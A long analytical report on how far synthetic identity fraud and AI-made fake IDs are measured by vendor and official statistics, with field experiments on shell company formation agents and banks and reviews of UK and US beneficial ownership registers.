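The widely quoted $3.3 billion is the amount US lenders had at risk from synthetic identity fraud on open credit cards, retail cards, car loans and personal loans at the end of 2024, up 3% on the year, according to TransUnion's *What is synthetic identity fraud*. TransUnion's 2026 report revises that figure to $3.1 billion, a cut about twice as large as the growth first reported. The revised series still shows slight growth in 2024, followed by a fall to $2.6 billion at the end of 2025 and to $2.4 billion in June 2026, the latest figure. TransUnion notes that the true amount at risk may be larger,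 since it measures only these kinds of credit.

### Where the totals above $20 billion come from

The large totals are estimates of annual losses, most of them from FiVerity. It estimated US losses at $20 billion for 2020, based on confirmed cases in its own network. The Federal Reserve repeated that figure in its material on miscategorisation, and the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) repeated FiVerity's estimate of $35 billion for 2023. Readers could easily mistake either figure for a central bank's own statistic. Equifax's *Synthetic identity fraud* gives a range of $20 billion to $40 billion, citing unnamed industry estimates.

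Other estimates are much lower. The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper used one from the consultancy Auriemma. *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud*, by the identity-check vendor Mitek, cites the research firm Datos Insights. Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud to hit $5B in two years* reports a Socure forecast based on an assumed share of accounts. Deloitte's *AI tools could help mitigate synthetic identity theft* gives a longer-term forecast.

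| Year | Losses | Who estimated them | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6 billion | Auriemma | US lenders, leaving out store cards and car lenders |
| 2020 | $20 billion | FiVerity | The US payments system |
| 2020 | $1.80 billion | Datos Insights | US unsecured credit, such as cards and personal loans |
| 2023 | $35 billion | FiVerity | Synthetic identity fraud in general |
| 2024 | $5 billion | Socure, as a forecast made in 2022 | US synthetic identity fraud |
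| 2025 | $2.94 billion | Datos Insights | US unsecured credit |
| 2030 | At least $23 billion | Deloitte, as a forecast | Synthetic identity fraud in general |

Deloitte's forecast for 2030 is lower than the loss FiVerity reported for 2023. The two estimates for 2020 differ by a factor of eleven, and differences in coverage are unlikely to explain the whole gap. FiVerity's total of $20 billion is also hard to reconcile with TransUnion's estimate that $2.0 billion of credit was open to synthetic identities at the end of 2021. Even if TransUnion had missed nine-tenths of such credit, fraudsters would have had to empty every account within a year to steal $20 billion, yet FiVerity says they may spend 18 months preparing one account.

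For consumer cards and loans, a few billion dollars a year is the better supported figure. Mitek describes the rise in Datos Insights' numbers as roughly 16% a year, but growth from $1.80 billion to $2.94 billion over five years is about 10% a year. According to CFO Dive, the same research projects losses above $3.1 billion for 2026.

### What official series cover

The best-known official figures measure individuals' losses to fraud of every kind. Apetrei (2026), in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*, cites the US Federal Trade Commission's total of $15.9 billion for 2025, up 27% from the previous year. Synthetic identity fraud usually costs lenders money rather than individuals, so this total could rise without any change in synthetic identity fraud.

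The Federal Reserve also cites losses of $6.2 billion from new-account fraud in 2024, more than double those of a decade earlier. This figure is more relevant to KYC checks, but it combines fraud using synthetic identities with fraud using stolen ones and fraud by people who open accounts dishonestly in their own names.

Britain has a similar gap. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a main official source on fraud there, is based on interviews with members of the public about crimes against them, and an invented borrower cannot be interviewed. Business polls do cover synthetic identities, which tie with scams as the most common type of fraud among UK companies in TransUnion's *Looking Ahead*, at 23%. The same survey's £88 billion estimate of companies' losses covers all types of fraud, and the 23% is not a share of that sum.

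### When a higher count means better detection

Most of the remaining numbers come from vendors, who count the cases they catch among their own customers' applicants. The table uses invented figures for one vendor to show how misleading these counts can be.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, with a better detector | Year 2, with better forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
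| Share caught | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Forgeries caught | 500 | 800 | 400 |
| Forgeries passed | 500 | 200 | 1,600 |

With the better detector, the vendor could announce a 60% rise in fraud in a year when 60% fewer forgeries got through. With better forgeries, it would report a 20% fall in fraud even though the number of forgeries that got through more than tripled. Real counts are even harder to interpret because they include honest applicants whom the software rejected by mistake. They also depend on the vendor's clients, since a vendor that serves online casinos will see more fraud than one that serves savings banks.

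TransUnion's wider rate of "suspected digital fraud" fell 26% in the United States in 2025. TransUnion acknowledges that its clients may have tuned their systems to let medium-risk transactions through, and that criminals may have found ways to avoid detection. According to a note in its *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026), the rate also includes transactions that clients refused for breaking company policy, which need not be fraud.

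The largest recent rise appears in LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Synthetic Identity Problem Is Getting Harder to Ignore*, where synthetic identities went from 1.4% of the fraud the company's customers reported worldwide in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The Federal Reserve repeated this as an eight-fold increase. But these figures are shares of reported fraud, so the rise could partly reflect changes in how customers label fraud or in how much other fraud they report.

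Relabelling alone probably does not explain the rise in the synthetic share. That share rose by 9.6 percentage points while the share for theft of a real person's identity fell by 3.5, so customers switching from one label to the other would account for little more than a third of the rise. The rest could have come from other categories. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Global State of Fraud 2026* (2026) reports that first-party fraud, in which people cheat under their own names, rose from 15% to 36% of all fraud in a single year, and notes that businesses can mistake it for synthetic identity fraud. Customers reported the new synthetic cases widely in online retail, media and gambling, so the rise is weak evidence about bank lending.

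SentiLink, a US vendor, avoids part of the problem by estimating a probability of fraud for every application, including those that lenders accepted. *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025?* (Custer, 2026) reports estimated rates of 0.58% for synthetic identities and 5.61% for identity theft across more than 236 million applications. SentiLink derives the probabilities from how past accounts performed, and Custer points out that lenders may confirm a fraud years after the application, or never. A new kind of synthetic identity that resembles good borrowers would therefore get a low probability at first.

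### AI's share of the forgeries

Sumsub's *AI Fake IDs and the New KYC Risk* (2026) gives the most direct estimate. Of the fake documents the vendor detected in 2025, 2% came from generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, over a period of only six months. The article has no figure for earlier years, so it doesn't show how fast the share is growing, though the share was presumably close to zero before such tools could draw a convincing ID card.

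AI forgeries made up 2% of detected fakes, but their share of all fakes depends on how often the software catches them. Suppose it catches 95% of conventional forgeries. If it catches AI forgeries equally often, they are 2% of all fakes submitted. If it catches half of them, their share is nearly 4%. If it catches one in ten, their share is about 16%, and they make up more than three quarters of the fakes it misses. The 2% figure would also understate AI's share if the software caught some AI forgeries without recognising how they were made.

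The figures also depend on what counts as AI-generated. OnlyFake's documents were mostly conventional templates with AI portraits, so a vendor could reasonably include or exclude them. Digital IT News' *AU10TIX Report Finds AI Identity Fraud Surpassing Forgery* reports that AU10TIX analysed 9 million checks in early 2026 and found more AI-generated identity fraud than physical forgery. This does not necessarily contradict Sumsub, since both categories could be small beside ordinary digital editing, and "identity fraud" can include false faces as well as documents.

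Supporting documents might be more affected, as an Australian survey seems to suggest. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,018 borrowers by the research platform OurTop10, in which 18% said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a mortgage application. The survey did not separate truthful documents from false ones, so someone who asked a chatbot to tidy a letter about his job could have answered yes. Only 6% said they had used AI to generate payslips or other proof of income.

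Information Age paraphrases the question without quoting it, and in one place extends it to loan negotiations, where some borrowers used AI to produce rival lenders' offers. The age figures also need caution, because rates of 56% for people aged 14 to 29 and 36% for those aged 30 to 45 can average 18% only if at least half the respondents were over 45. The survey is fair evidence that borrowers now use AI on their paperwork, but it does not show that one in five committed fraud.

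Some of the damage may come from people who forge no identity. Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports Socure research from October in which offenders targeted more businesses and exploited genuine identities to get past traditional checks. Counts of fake documents and synthetic identities would not include these offenders. Similarly, *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (SentiLink, 2026) reports that identity theft in the first half of the year was higher than in any earlier report, while synthetic fraud was lower than a year before.

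### Before and after cheap image generation

OnlyFake automated its service in 2023, and general image models could imitate a passport by the spring of 2025. If these tools had greatly increased synthetic identity fraud in lending, the trend should have turned upwards in those years. The exposure TransUnion reported grew by 35% in 2022, 11% in 2023 and 3% in 2024, then shrank by 16% in 2025. In SentiLink's data, the synthetic share of applications fell from 1% to 0.75% during the second half of 2024 (Kratovil, 2025, *SentiLink Releases New Fraud Trends Report for 2H 2024*), and it has since drifted lower. Equifax reported a 50% jump in losses between 2022 and 2023, which is too early for the newer image models to explain.

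Only the share of reported fraud in LexisNexis's data and the debts that consumers had removed from their files show a sudden rise, and neither series shows that forged documents were responsible. Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing* describes research by Javelin, a consultancy, in which identity fraud losses were stable while new-account fraud surged. This is roughly what one would expect if forgery had become easy but cashing out had not. However, Javelin's total also includes fraud on existing accounts, which may have fallen for other reasons.

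Timing could also hide an effect. An identity created in April 2025 and built up for 18 months would bust out in October 2026, and its losses would appear in 2027. Exposure should change sooner, because the accounts are open during the build-up, but only if TransUnion recognises them as synthetic. The fall in exposure could mean that lenders are keeping synthetic identities out, that fraudsters have moved to other industries, as TransUnion suggests, or that newer identities are harder to spot.

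Banks hold the data needed to distinguish these explanations. A bank that has kept its document images could run one unchanged detector over every image received since 2021, which would remove the effect of improving detection software. To find forgeries the detector missed, it would then need to draw a random sample of accepted accounts and confirm each identity with an issuer. Estimating a fraud rate of about 0.6% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take roughly 23,000 accounts for each period. Examiners could record whether each forgery was a template, an AI edit, a wholly generated image or a photographed card.

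The bank would also have to group accounts by the month they opened, track them for at least two years, and count unpaid debts as well as recognised fraud. If cheap images increased this kind of fraud, false identities should be more common among accounts opened after image-making tools spread.

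## Field experiments that asked for shell companies and bank accounts

Fraud statistics count the false identities that people submit, but a criminal may be able to hide behind a company without submitting one, because the businesses that sell companies do not always ask who is buying. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman measured how often these businesses ask by writing to them as customers.

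The researchers wrote to company formation agents, businesses that set up companies for a fee, often within days. Under the FATF standard, countries should be able to trace a company to its beneficial owner, and usually only the agent could record who that was. When Sharman wrote U4's *Tackling shell companies* in 2012, he knew of only one company register, Jersey's, that held proof of owners' identity. Many countries did not regulate agents.

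### Replies from formation agents

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) describes fieldwork between March 2011 and July 2012 in which more than 7,400 emails went to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what identity documents the agent would need.

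The researchers counted an agent as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of a photo identity document, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no photo identity document. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, reports that 48% of replies fell short of full compliance. In 22% of replies the agent wanted no identity document at all, and in 26% the agent accepted an ordinary copy. The remaining replies were split roughly equally between agents who wanted a certified copy and agents who refused the business.

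The 48% figure is based on the international standard, so an agent in a country without its own rule may not have broken any national law. The coding was also based only on documents. An agent who took an ordinary scan and then confirmed it with the passport's issuer would have counted as partly compliant, although checking with the issuer is arguably better than relying on a notary's stamp.

### What changed when the customer looked riskier

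The FATF standard tells businesses to examine risky customers more closely. To test whether agents did so, the researchers randomly assigned them different customer profiles, so that differences in the replies would reflect the customer and not the kind of agent. The low-risk customer came from a wealthy country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Another came from a highly corrupt country and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Some customers offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

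The table gives the results outside the United States, as percentages of emails sent. The last column is calculated from Zimmerman's counts.

| Customer | No reply | Refused | Certified copy required | Ordinary copy required | No identity document required | Offers that required no identity document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 23% |
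| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 17% |
| Offered to pay extra | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 16% |

Agents offered fewer anonymous companies to the customer with the terrorism profile, mainly because fewer of them replied. Those who did make an offer were almost as likely to require no identity document as they were with the low-risk customer. Zimmerman describes the drop in anonymous offers as better compliance, but agents also asked for certified copies less often. The corruption profile barely changed the share of emails that produced an anonymous offer.

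American agents seldom replied, but of the 108 who made an offer to the low-risk customer, 92 did not ask for an identity document. According to BYU News, the only cue besides terrorism that seemed to deter agents was a mention of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. That mention cut anonymous offers from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%. Even then, 42 of the 56 agents who made an offer did not ask for an identity document.

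Telling agents about the FATF rule had no clear effect on what they did, even though Allred and colleagues found in a later survey that about 70% of agents had not known of the international standards.

### Tax havens, and where a forged document would help

Agents in tax havens were the strictest. In the part of the data that Allred and colleagues analysed, 36.5% of emails to tax havens led to a request for a certified copy, compared with 13.3% in other members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and 9.6% in developing countries. Allred and colleagues suggest that havens responded to outside scrutiny because they are small, depend on the incorporation business and have much to lose if the FATF blacklists them.

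Formal rules seem to explain some of the variation between countries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared agents' behaviour with an index of each country's laws on financial secrecy and money laundering. The index accounted for about 17% of the differences in compliance, though compliance in the United States was well below what its laws would predict. The FATF's grades for the rule on company ownership accounted for less than 4% of the differences between agents, and its grades for two related rules accounted for almost none.

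The same data can be used to estimate how much a forged document would help a buyer. A customer without one can buy anonymously only from agents who ask for no documents. With a convincing picture of a passport, he can also buy from agents who accept an ordinary copy. The table is based on the assumption that those agents would accept the picture.

| Agents in | Emails that led to an offer with no identity document | Emails that led to an offer with no document or an ordinary copy | Average emails per company without a forgery | Average emails per company with a convincing picture |
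|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 4.8% | 23.6% | 21 | 4 |
| OECD countries | 13.1% | 27.4% | 8 | 4 |
| Developing countries | 7.9% | 24.7% | 13 | 4 |

A buyer needs a forgery only when an agent asks for the right document. Cheaper false passports would hardly matter to a buyer willing to send eight emails to agents in OECD countries, who could do without one. In tax havens, a forgery cuts the number of emails needed from 21 to four, removing most of the stricter agents' advantage. Cheap forgery therefore does the most harm to agents who ask for a document but accept a plain picture of it.

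The researchers never submitted a document, so the last column is a best case for the forger. Some agents who accept an ordinary copy presumably examine it. Agents who insist on a certified copy are harder to fool, but if the copy arrives as an email attachment, a forger could imitate the notary's certification too.

### The same request ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 emails. By then many governments had rewritten their rules on company ownership. The table shows the results for both rounds, as percentages of all emails.

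| Response | 2011–2012 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified copy required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary copy required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identity document required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

A customer needed an average of about 11 emails to find an anonymous company in the earlier round and about 10 in the later one, a difference Findley and colleagues consider too small to mean much. The change was larger among agents who made an offer. The share of them who asked for no identity document rose from about 30% to 40%, and the share who asked for a certified copy fell from 34% to 23%.

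Each round involved thousands of emails, so the drop in requests for certified copies is unlikely to be due to chance, but a different mix of firms could have caused it. The researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and may have found more agents who serve only domestic customers. New firms had also opened and others had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. The percentages for the later round add up to slightly more than 100, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

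The comparison is good evidence that ten years of new rules had not made agents noticeably stricter, but weak evidence that agents had become laxer. It does not capture any benefit from the ownership registers that some countries set up during that time, because the coding covered only what agents asked for.

### Asking banks for accounts

An anonymous company is of limited use to a launderer until it has a bank account, and regulators supervise banks much more closely than formation agents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, a conference paper, describe an experiment on banks that later appeared in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?*

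This time the researchers incorporated a dozen real companies, because a false written statement to a bank can be a crime. One was still going through registration in Pakistan two years later. The low-risk companies were in Australia and New Zealand. Others were in Britain, the United States, two tax havens (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles) and two countries with serious corruption problems (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh). Those in Pakistan signalled a risk of terrorist financing.

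Research assistants wrote under their own names on behalf of each company, whose beneficial owner was one of the researchers. They described the company as a consultancy that needed an account for international transfers, and asked what documents the bank would require. They approached about 5,000 banks, three times each. The list included the headquarters of every bank in SWIFT, the network banks use for international payment messages, and a random sample of branches. They also sent about 7,000 emails to intermediaries that help companies open accounts.

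Half of the emails contained an extra sentence, such as a reference to international rules or a statement that the owner would not reveal his identity. The emails also gave the company's recent business as $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, chosen at random.

The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, a rate of 22.7%. The coding was more lenient than in the shell company experiment, since any demand for the beneficial owner's identity document counted as compliance.

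Banks were more likely to refuse companies linked to Pakistan and those whose owner wanted secrecy, and less likely to make them an offer, whether or not it required the owner's identity document. Among banks that replied, the other signals of risk had little effect, except that fewer banks asked tax-haven companies for the owner's identity, although the higher risk called for more checks. The amount of business made no significant difference, although the largest figure was 60 times the smallest. In a survey beforehand, 116 scholars had predicted much stronger reactions to risk.

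The conference paper attributes the result to large banks' standard procedures, which let staff accept or refuse a customer but not adjust the questions. In their summary of the published article, the researchers are more cautious, saying that this explanation may be consistent with the evidence.

The conference paper reports how banks' replies differed between types of customer but gives no overall compliance rate. A bank that treats every customer alike could be strict with all of them or lax with all of them, so the paper is much better evidence that banks ignored risk than that they would have opened anonymous accounts. A standard list of documents still helps a forger, because he can find out what is on it before he applies and will face the same list however suspicious he looks.

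The finding most relevant to document checks is that, in about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the bank or intermediary did not specify that they had to belong to the beneficial owner. The research assistant could apparently have sent her own genuine passport, and the bank would still not have known who owned the company. She was in the same position as the student in the earlier example, except that she openly acted for someone else.

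Formation agents openly sell the services of nominee directors, who may serve in hundreds of companies without knowing what any of them does. Some replies in the field experiments may have been loosely worded, and an account-opening team could have asked for the owner's passport later.

### Enquiries, silence and later forgeries

A bank's emailed reply about an account does not show whether it would actually open one. For formation agents, there is some evidence that they keep to the requirements in their first reply. In an earlier audit that Allred and colleagues describe, Sharman followed 45 agents to the last step before incorporation and bought three companies, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. None of the agents changed its requirements along the way.

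The researchers offer no such check for banks, where the person who answers enquiries may not be the one who approves accounts, so the bank replies are best read as what banks tell a prospective customer. The formation agents in the sample may have been better behaved than the trade as a whole, because the researchers found most of them through internet searches, and a firm that wants to avoid attention would be harder to find.

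Silence is harder to interpret, since an agent or bank that ignores an email may be screening out a dubious customer or may never answer strangers. Before the bank experiment, the researchers sent a harmless enquiry about services for international customers, and roughly 75% of banks ignored it. In the experiment itself, 77% did not reply, so deliberate screening can explain only a small part of the silence on average. The researchers also tried to phone 95 of the silent banks, and more than three quarters were unreachable. Fewer than 5% of the silent formation agents answered a harmless follow-up.

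Some agents do screen this way. The terrorism profile raised the share of unanswered emails from 45% to 58%. But a criminal who gets no reply can write to another agent. If each email has a 10% chance of producing an anonymous company, as in the later round, and the chances are independent, 20 emails give him an 88% chance of at least one offer. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for repeated attempts at one bank's document check, because an agent usually can't know that others have refused the same customer.

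A bigger limitation is that the last emails went out in 2021, two years before OnlyFake automated its service. The experiments show what agents and banks asked for when a good false passport was harder to get, but they did not test how well anyone would have spotted one. If agents still ask for the same things, cheap forgery has increased the offers open to a forger from 10% of emails, which produced an offer requiring no identity document, to 19%, which produced one requiring either no document or an ordinary copy. Agents may since have added safeguards, such as a selfie match or an issuer check.

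A new round of emails would show whether they have, but testing whether an agent accepts forged documents would require submitting one. Academics could hardly submit forgeries to banks, since even a false statement may be fraud. Government investigators are better placed to run such a test, as the US Government Accountability Office did at driving licence counters in 2012.

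## Company and ownership registers before and after reform

The email experiments could not cover the main reform of that decade, in which many governments began collecting the names of beneficial owners themselves. An official register gives a bank a second source on who owns a company, but its value depends on what the registrar checks before accepting an entry.

### Registers that record and registers that verify

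Some registrars publish any filing that is complete and paid for, so an entry in their registers proves only that somebody filed it. Other registrars first confirm some of the contents, for example that a named director is a real person who knows about the appointment.

If the investor behind the bicycle importer wants to stay hidden, he can file the student's name as the owner and give the bank a shareholder list with the same name on it. The two records will match because he wrote both, so the bank learns nothing by comparing them. The comparison does harm if the bank then asks fewer questions.

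Suppose a bank compares the owners named by 10,000 corporate applicants with those on the company register. One hundred applicants conceal their owner, each giving the register and the bank the same false name. Of the 9,900 honest companies, 5% have forgotten to report a recent sale of shares to the register. The bank finds 495 mismatches, all from honest companies. If the registrar verified the identity of everyone named, the 100 could no longer invent an owner without getting a forged document past the registrar, but they could still use a front person, whose name would match.

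Errors in a register also spread. If a bank copies a false name from the register into its file and a credit bureau copies it into a report, the name seems to have three sources when it has one. This will matter more in the EU from July 2027, when banks will always have to consult the ownership registers.

### The United Kingdom's old register

According to Sheldon's *A Practical Guide to Identity Verification* (2026), until recently anyone in the world could set up a company at Companies House, the UK's registrar, and file documents under a fictitious name or false identity. Directors could even register as Donald Duck, Colliander recounts in *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (2026).

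Before the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the company register did not check the identities of directors and owners, so fraudsters did not need forged documents and cheaper forgeries made no difference to them. The Act introduced identity checks, so the price and quality of forged documents now affect how many false directors get onto the register.

### Verification from 18 November 2025

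People could verify their identity voluntarily from 8 April 2025, according to *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* (2025). Since 18 November 2025 the law has required it of directors and of "people with significant control", the UK term for beneficial owners, such as someone who holds more than 25% of the shares or can appoint the directors. Verification has four steps:

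1. The person proves their identity once, either free of charge through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, or through an authorised agent, who may charge a fee.
2. They receive an 11-digit personal code.
3. They attach the code to each role they hold. Directors' codes go in with the company's confirmation statement, the annual filing in which a company confirms its details. Owners use a separate online service, so someone who is both a director and an owner must give the code twice.
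4. For owners, the service compares the details from the identity check with those on the register. If a date of birth differs, for example, the owner cannot attach the code until somebody corrects the record.

The deadlines in the table come from Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) and the registrar's report on the first year.

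| Role | When the person must verify |
|---|---|
| Director of a new company | Before the company can exist |
| New director of an existing company | Before the appointment |
| New owner | Within 14 days |
| Existing director | With the confirmation statement due between 18 November 2025 and 17 November 2026 |
| Existing owner who is also a director | In a 14-day period tied to the confirmation statement |
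| Existing owner who is not a director | In the first 14 days of their birth month |

A director who acts without verifying breaks the law, and the company may be breaking it too, according to Companies House (2025).

The check answers only one question, which ACCA's *Companies House identity verification* (2025) gives as "Is this person who they say they are?" The summary doesn't mention checking who controls the company. Each company still decides whom to name as its owners, so the paid student could verify her identity honestly and be registered as the owner of a company that a stranger runs. A bank might trust her more because she is verified.

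Verification makes front persons easier to notice. Each person has one verified identity for all their roles, so a student who lends her name to 40 companies appears as one person with 40 roles. On the old register, she could have used a different spelling or date of birth each time.

### Authorised agents

The authorised agents are businesses already supervised for anti-money-laundering compliance, including accountants, solicitors, chartered secretaries and company formation agents (Companies House, 2025). The agent examines the person's identity documents and then tells Companies House that it has verified them. Companies House guidance sets minimum checks, but agents may carry them out remotely and may use commercial identity-check providers. Some entries on the register may therefore depend on the kind of product DHS tested.

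Formation agents are an awkward choice for this job because a forger can choose which one to approach. In the later email experiment, 40% of the agents who made an offer asked for no identity document. UK agents now have a legal duty and a published standard, so their behaviour may well have improved, but a forger can still look for the lax ones. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents accept 1% of forgeries and the other ten accept half of them. The average false accept rate is about 1.5%, but a forger who knows which ten are lax has a 50% chance of success.

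A forger can try several agents, but the registrar knows which agent sent each confirmation. When it discovers a false director, it can recheck everyone else that agent verified.

### What the first year's figures count

On the first anniversary, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied and more than 12 million appointments had been verified. An appointment is one role in one company, and Sheldon says over seven million people must verify. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners.

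The 75,000 corrections amount to about 0.6% of the appointments, but this figure does not measure the share of false directors. A person whose details do not match has to get the record corrected, so many of the corrections probably came from honest people with a mistyped date of birth, while an invented director would not ask for a correction.

The totals also don't give a false accept rate, because they count people who passed without showing how many were impostors. If impostors had made 12,000 attempts to verify, a check as strong as the best product in the DHS rally would have passed about 100 of them, and one with a 13.79% false accept rate would have passed about 1,650. Either number would be too small to notice in a total of 12 million. The closest published evidence on the burden for honest people is a survey in which 86% of customers found the process straightforward.

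The figures also don't show how verification affected new incorporations. These could fall because fraudsters gave up, because honest founders found the process tiresome, or because the economy weakened. A count of applicants who started verification but never finished would be more useful, especially if the registrar followed up a sample of them.

### Prosecutions and overdue companies

The first convictions came at City of London Magistrates' Court on 16 September 2026. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes fines of £80, £166 and £307 for three directors, plus costs. Two had kept acting as directors without verifying their identities, one for about nine months after her deadline. The third had verified his own identity but failed to stop a fellow director acting without verifying. Both late directors eventually passed the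 check, so these cases involved no false identity.

Fines suit people like these, who exist and can be summoned, but they are useless against an invented director. The registrar's main leverage over a company with such a director is that the company cannot file its confirmation statement. Companies House also plans to put notes on the public register against people who miss the deadline. *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database* (Liang, 2026) reports that the registrar gained access in September 2026 to this shared record of fraud cases. The access may help more with front persons, because it can give the registrar evidence from outside a company's own filings.

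Companies whose directors cannot verify their identities should accumulate among the late filers. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, by Shareflo, which sells share-register and compliance software, looked for them among more than three million active private companies. On 1 September 2026, 52,397 companies with at least one human director were well overdue but had not been so late the year before. By 19 September, 13,401 of them had filed. Of the remaining 38,996, only 5,321 had directors who had all verified elsewhere, leaving 33,675 with at least one apparently unverified director.

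Shareflo makes a good case that the new rule caused the delays. Compared with a year earlier, 138.5% more companies were between one and twelve months behind with their filing, while the number with shorter delays grew modestly and the number with very long delays hardly changed. If firms had become less careful, all three groups should have grown.

It is much harder to tell why the directors did not verify. Shareflo looked for signs that they had verified through another company, but this cannot work for someone who runs only one. A director could also be ill, abroad or unaware of the rule, or might have abandoned the business without closing it. A quarter of the original group verified within 18 days, so many were just late.

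Shareflo also found that the remaining companies were concentrated in sectors such as hospitality, construction and transport, and in deprived urban areas. Shareflo associates these sectors with fraud, but they also contain many small firms with little money for an accountant. It acknowledges that its research does not establish fraud at any particular company.

The official figures include a much larger group that has yet to comply. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that on 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. Among three million companies, 11.4% would be about 340,000, ten times Shareflo's count. The people behind these companies include both fictitious people and real people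 who will soon verify. Some are there through oversight, since the registrar has found that directors who are also owners easily miss the second step, according to ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*.

Companies House could separate these groups by trying to trace a random sample of a few hundred unverified directors through tax records, visits or telephone calls. The number it could not trace would measure false directors far better than a count of overdue filings.

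### A flaw in the filing system

Verification protects an entry only if strangers cannot alter it afterwards. On 13 March 2026 Companies House identified a fault in WebFiling, its online filing service, that could have let any logged-in user see or change certain details of other companies. According to HSF Kramer's *WebFiling security issue* (2026), the details included directors' dates of birth and home addresses, and users might also have been able to file accounts or changes of director for those companies. The fault came from an October 2025 update made as part of the reforms.

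Companies House closed the service that afternoon and reopened it three days later. Passwords and identity verification data remained secure, according to LexisNexis' *Companies House issues update on WebFiling security issue* (2026). But the fault had existed for about five months, including the first four months of mandatory identity verification. During that time, an intruder might have changed an honest company's record without passing an identity check. A bank checking the register would have seen no sign of this. Banks therefore have good reason to ask a company about any recent change of director before relying on its entry.

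### The United States' ownership database

Companies in the United States register with a state, and states differ in how much they ask about owners. Congress tried to fill the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN for a confidential database that police and other agencies could search. Each report included an image of the owner's passport, driving licence or similar document. FinCEN did not have to confirm a report with anyone before storing it, so the database mostly recorded what companies said about themselves.

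The table covers the law from its passage to the latest lawsuit. Most of the dates come from Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The Act becomes law |
| 1 January 2024 | Reporting begins |
| 3 December 2024 | A Texas court blocks the law nationwide |
| 18 February 2025 | The last nationwide block ends |
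| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury stops enforcing the law against US citizens and domestic companies |
| 26 March 2025 | An interim rule exempts them |
| 16 December 2025 | A federal appeals court upholds the law |
| 11 August 2026 | FinCEN issues a final rule making the exemption permanent |
| 5 October 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to hear two challenges to the law |
| 27 October 2026 | Twenty states and the District of Columbia sue to restore reporting |

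The interim rule cut the number of companies that had to report their owners from about 32 million to about 20,000, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The remaining companies are foreign ones registered to do business in a US state, and they do not have to name owners who are US persons.

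### The government's reasons

The government's main argument is cost. FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), cites an earlier estimate that first reports would require $21.7 billion of labour in the first year, or roughly $680 per company. Most of the companies are small businesses, and the Treasury regards the vast majority as legitimate. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the change "a victory for common sense" that did not compromise national security.

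Some states support this position. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* reports that 26 states are backing a court challenge to the Act, partly because they regard company law as a state matter.

The Act allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies only if it finds that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement and national security agencies. The Treasury made that finding with the agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. It acknowledged that the exemption could increase the risk of illicit finance, but expected banks to reduce that risk because they must still ask corporate customers who their owners are. FinCEN also conceded that it had not yet done the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost reports.

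Agencies' use of the database gives the government some support. The congressional auditor reported in June 2026 that agencies' searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low until March 2026 (GAO, 2026). FinCEN attributed the fall to lawsuits, changes to the programme and the interim rule. But the drop came two months before the first nationwide court order and five months before the interim rule, so neither can explain why searches first fell.

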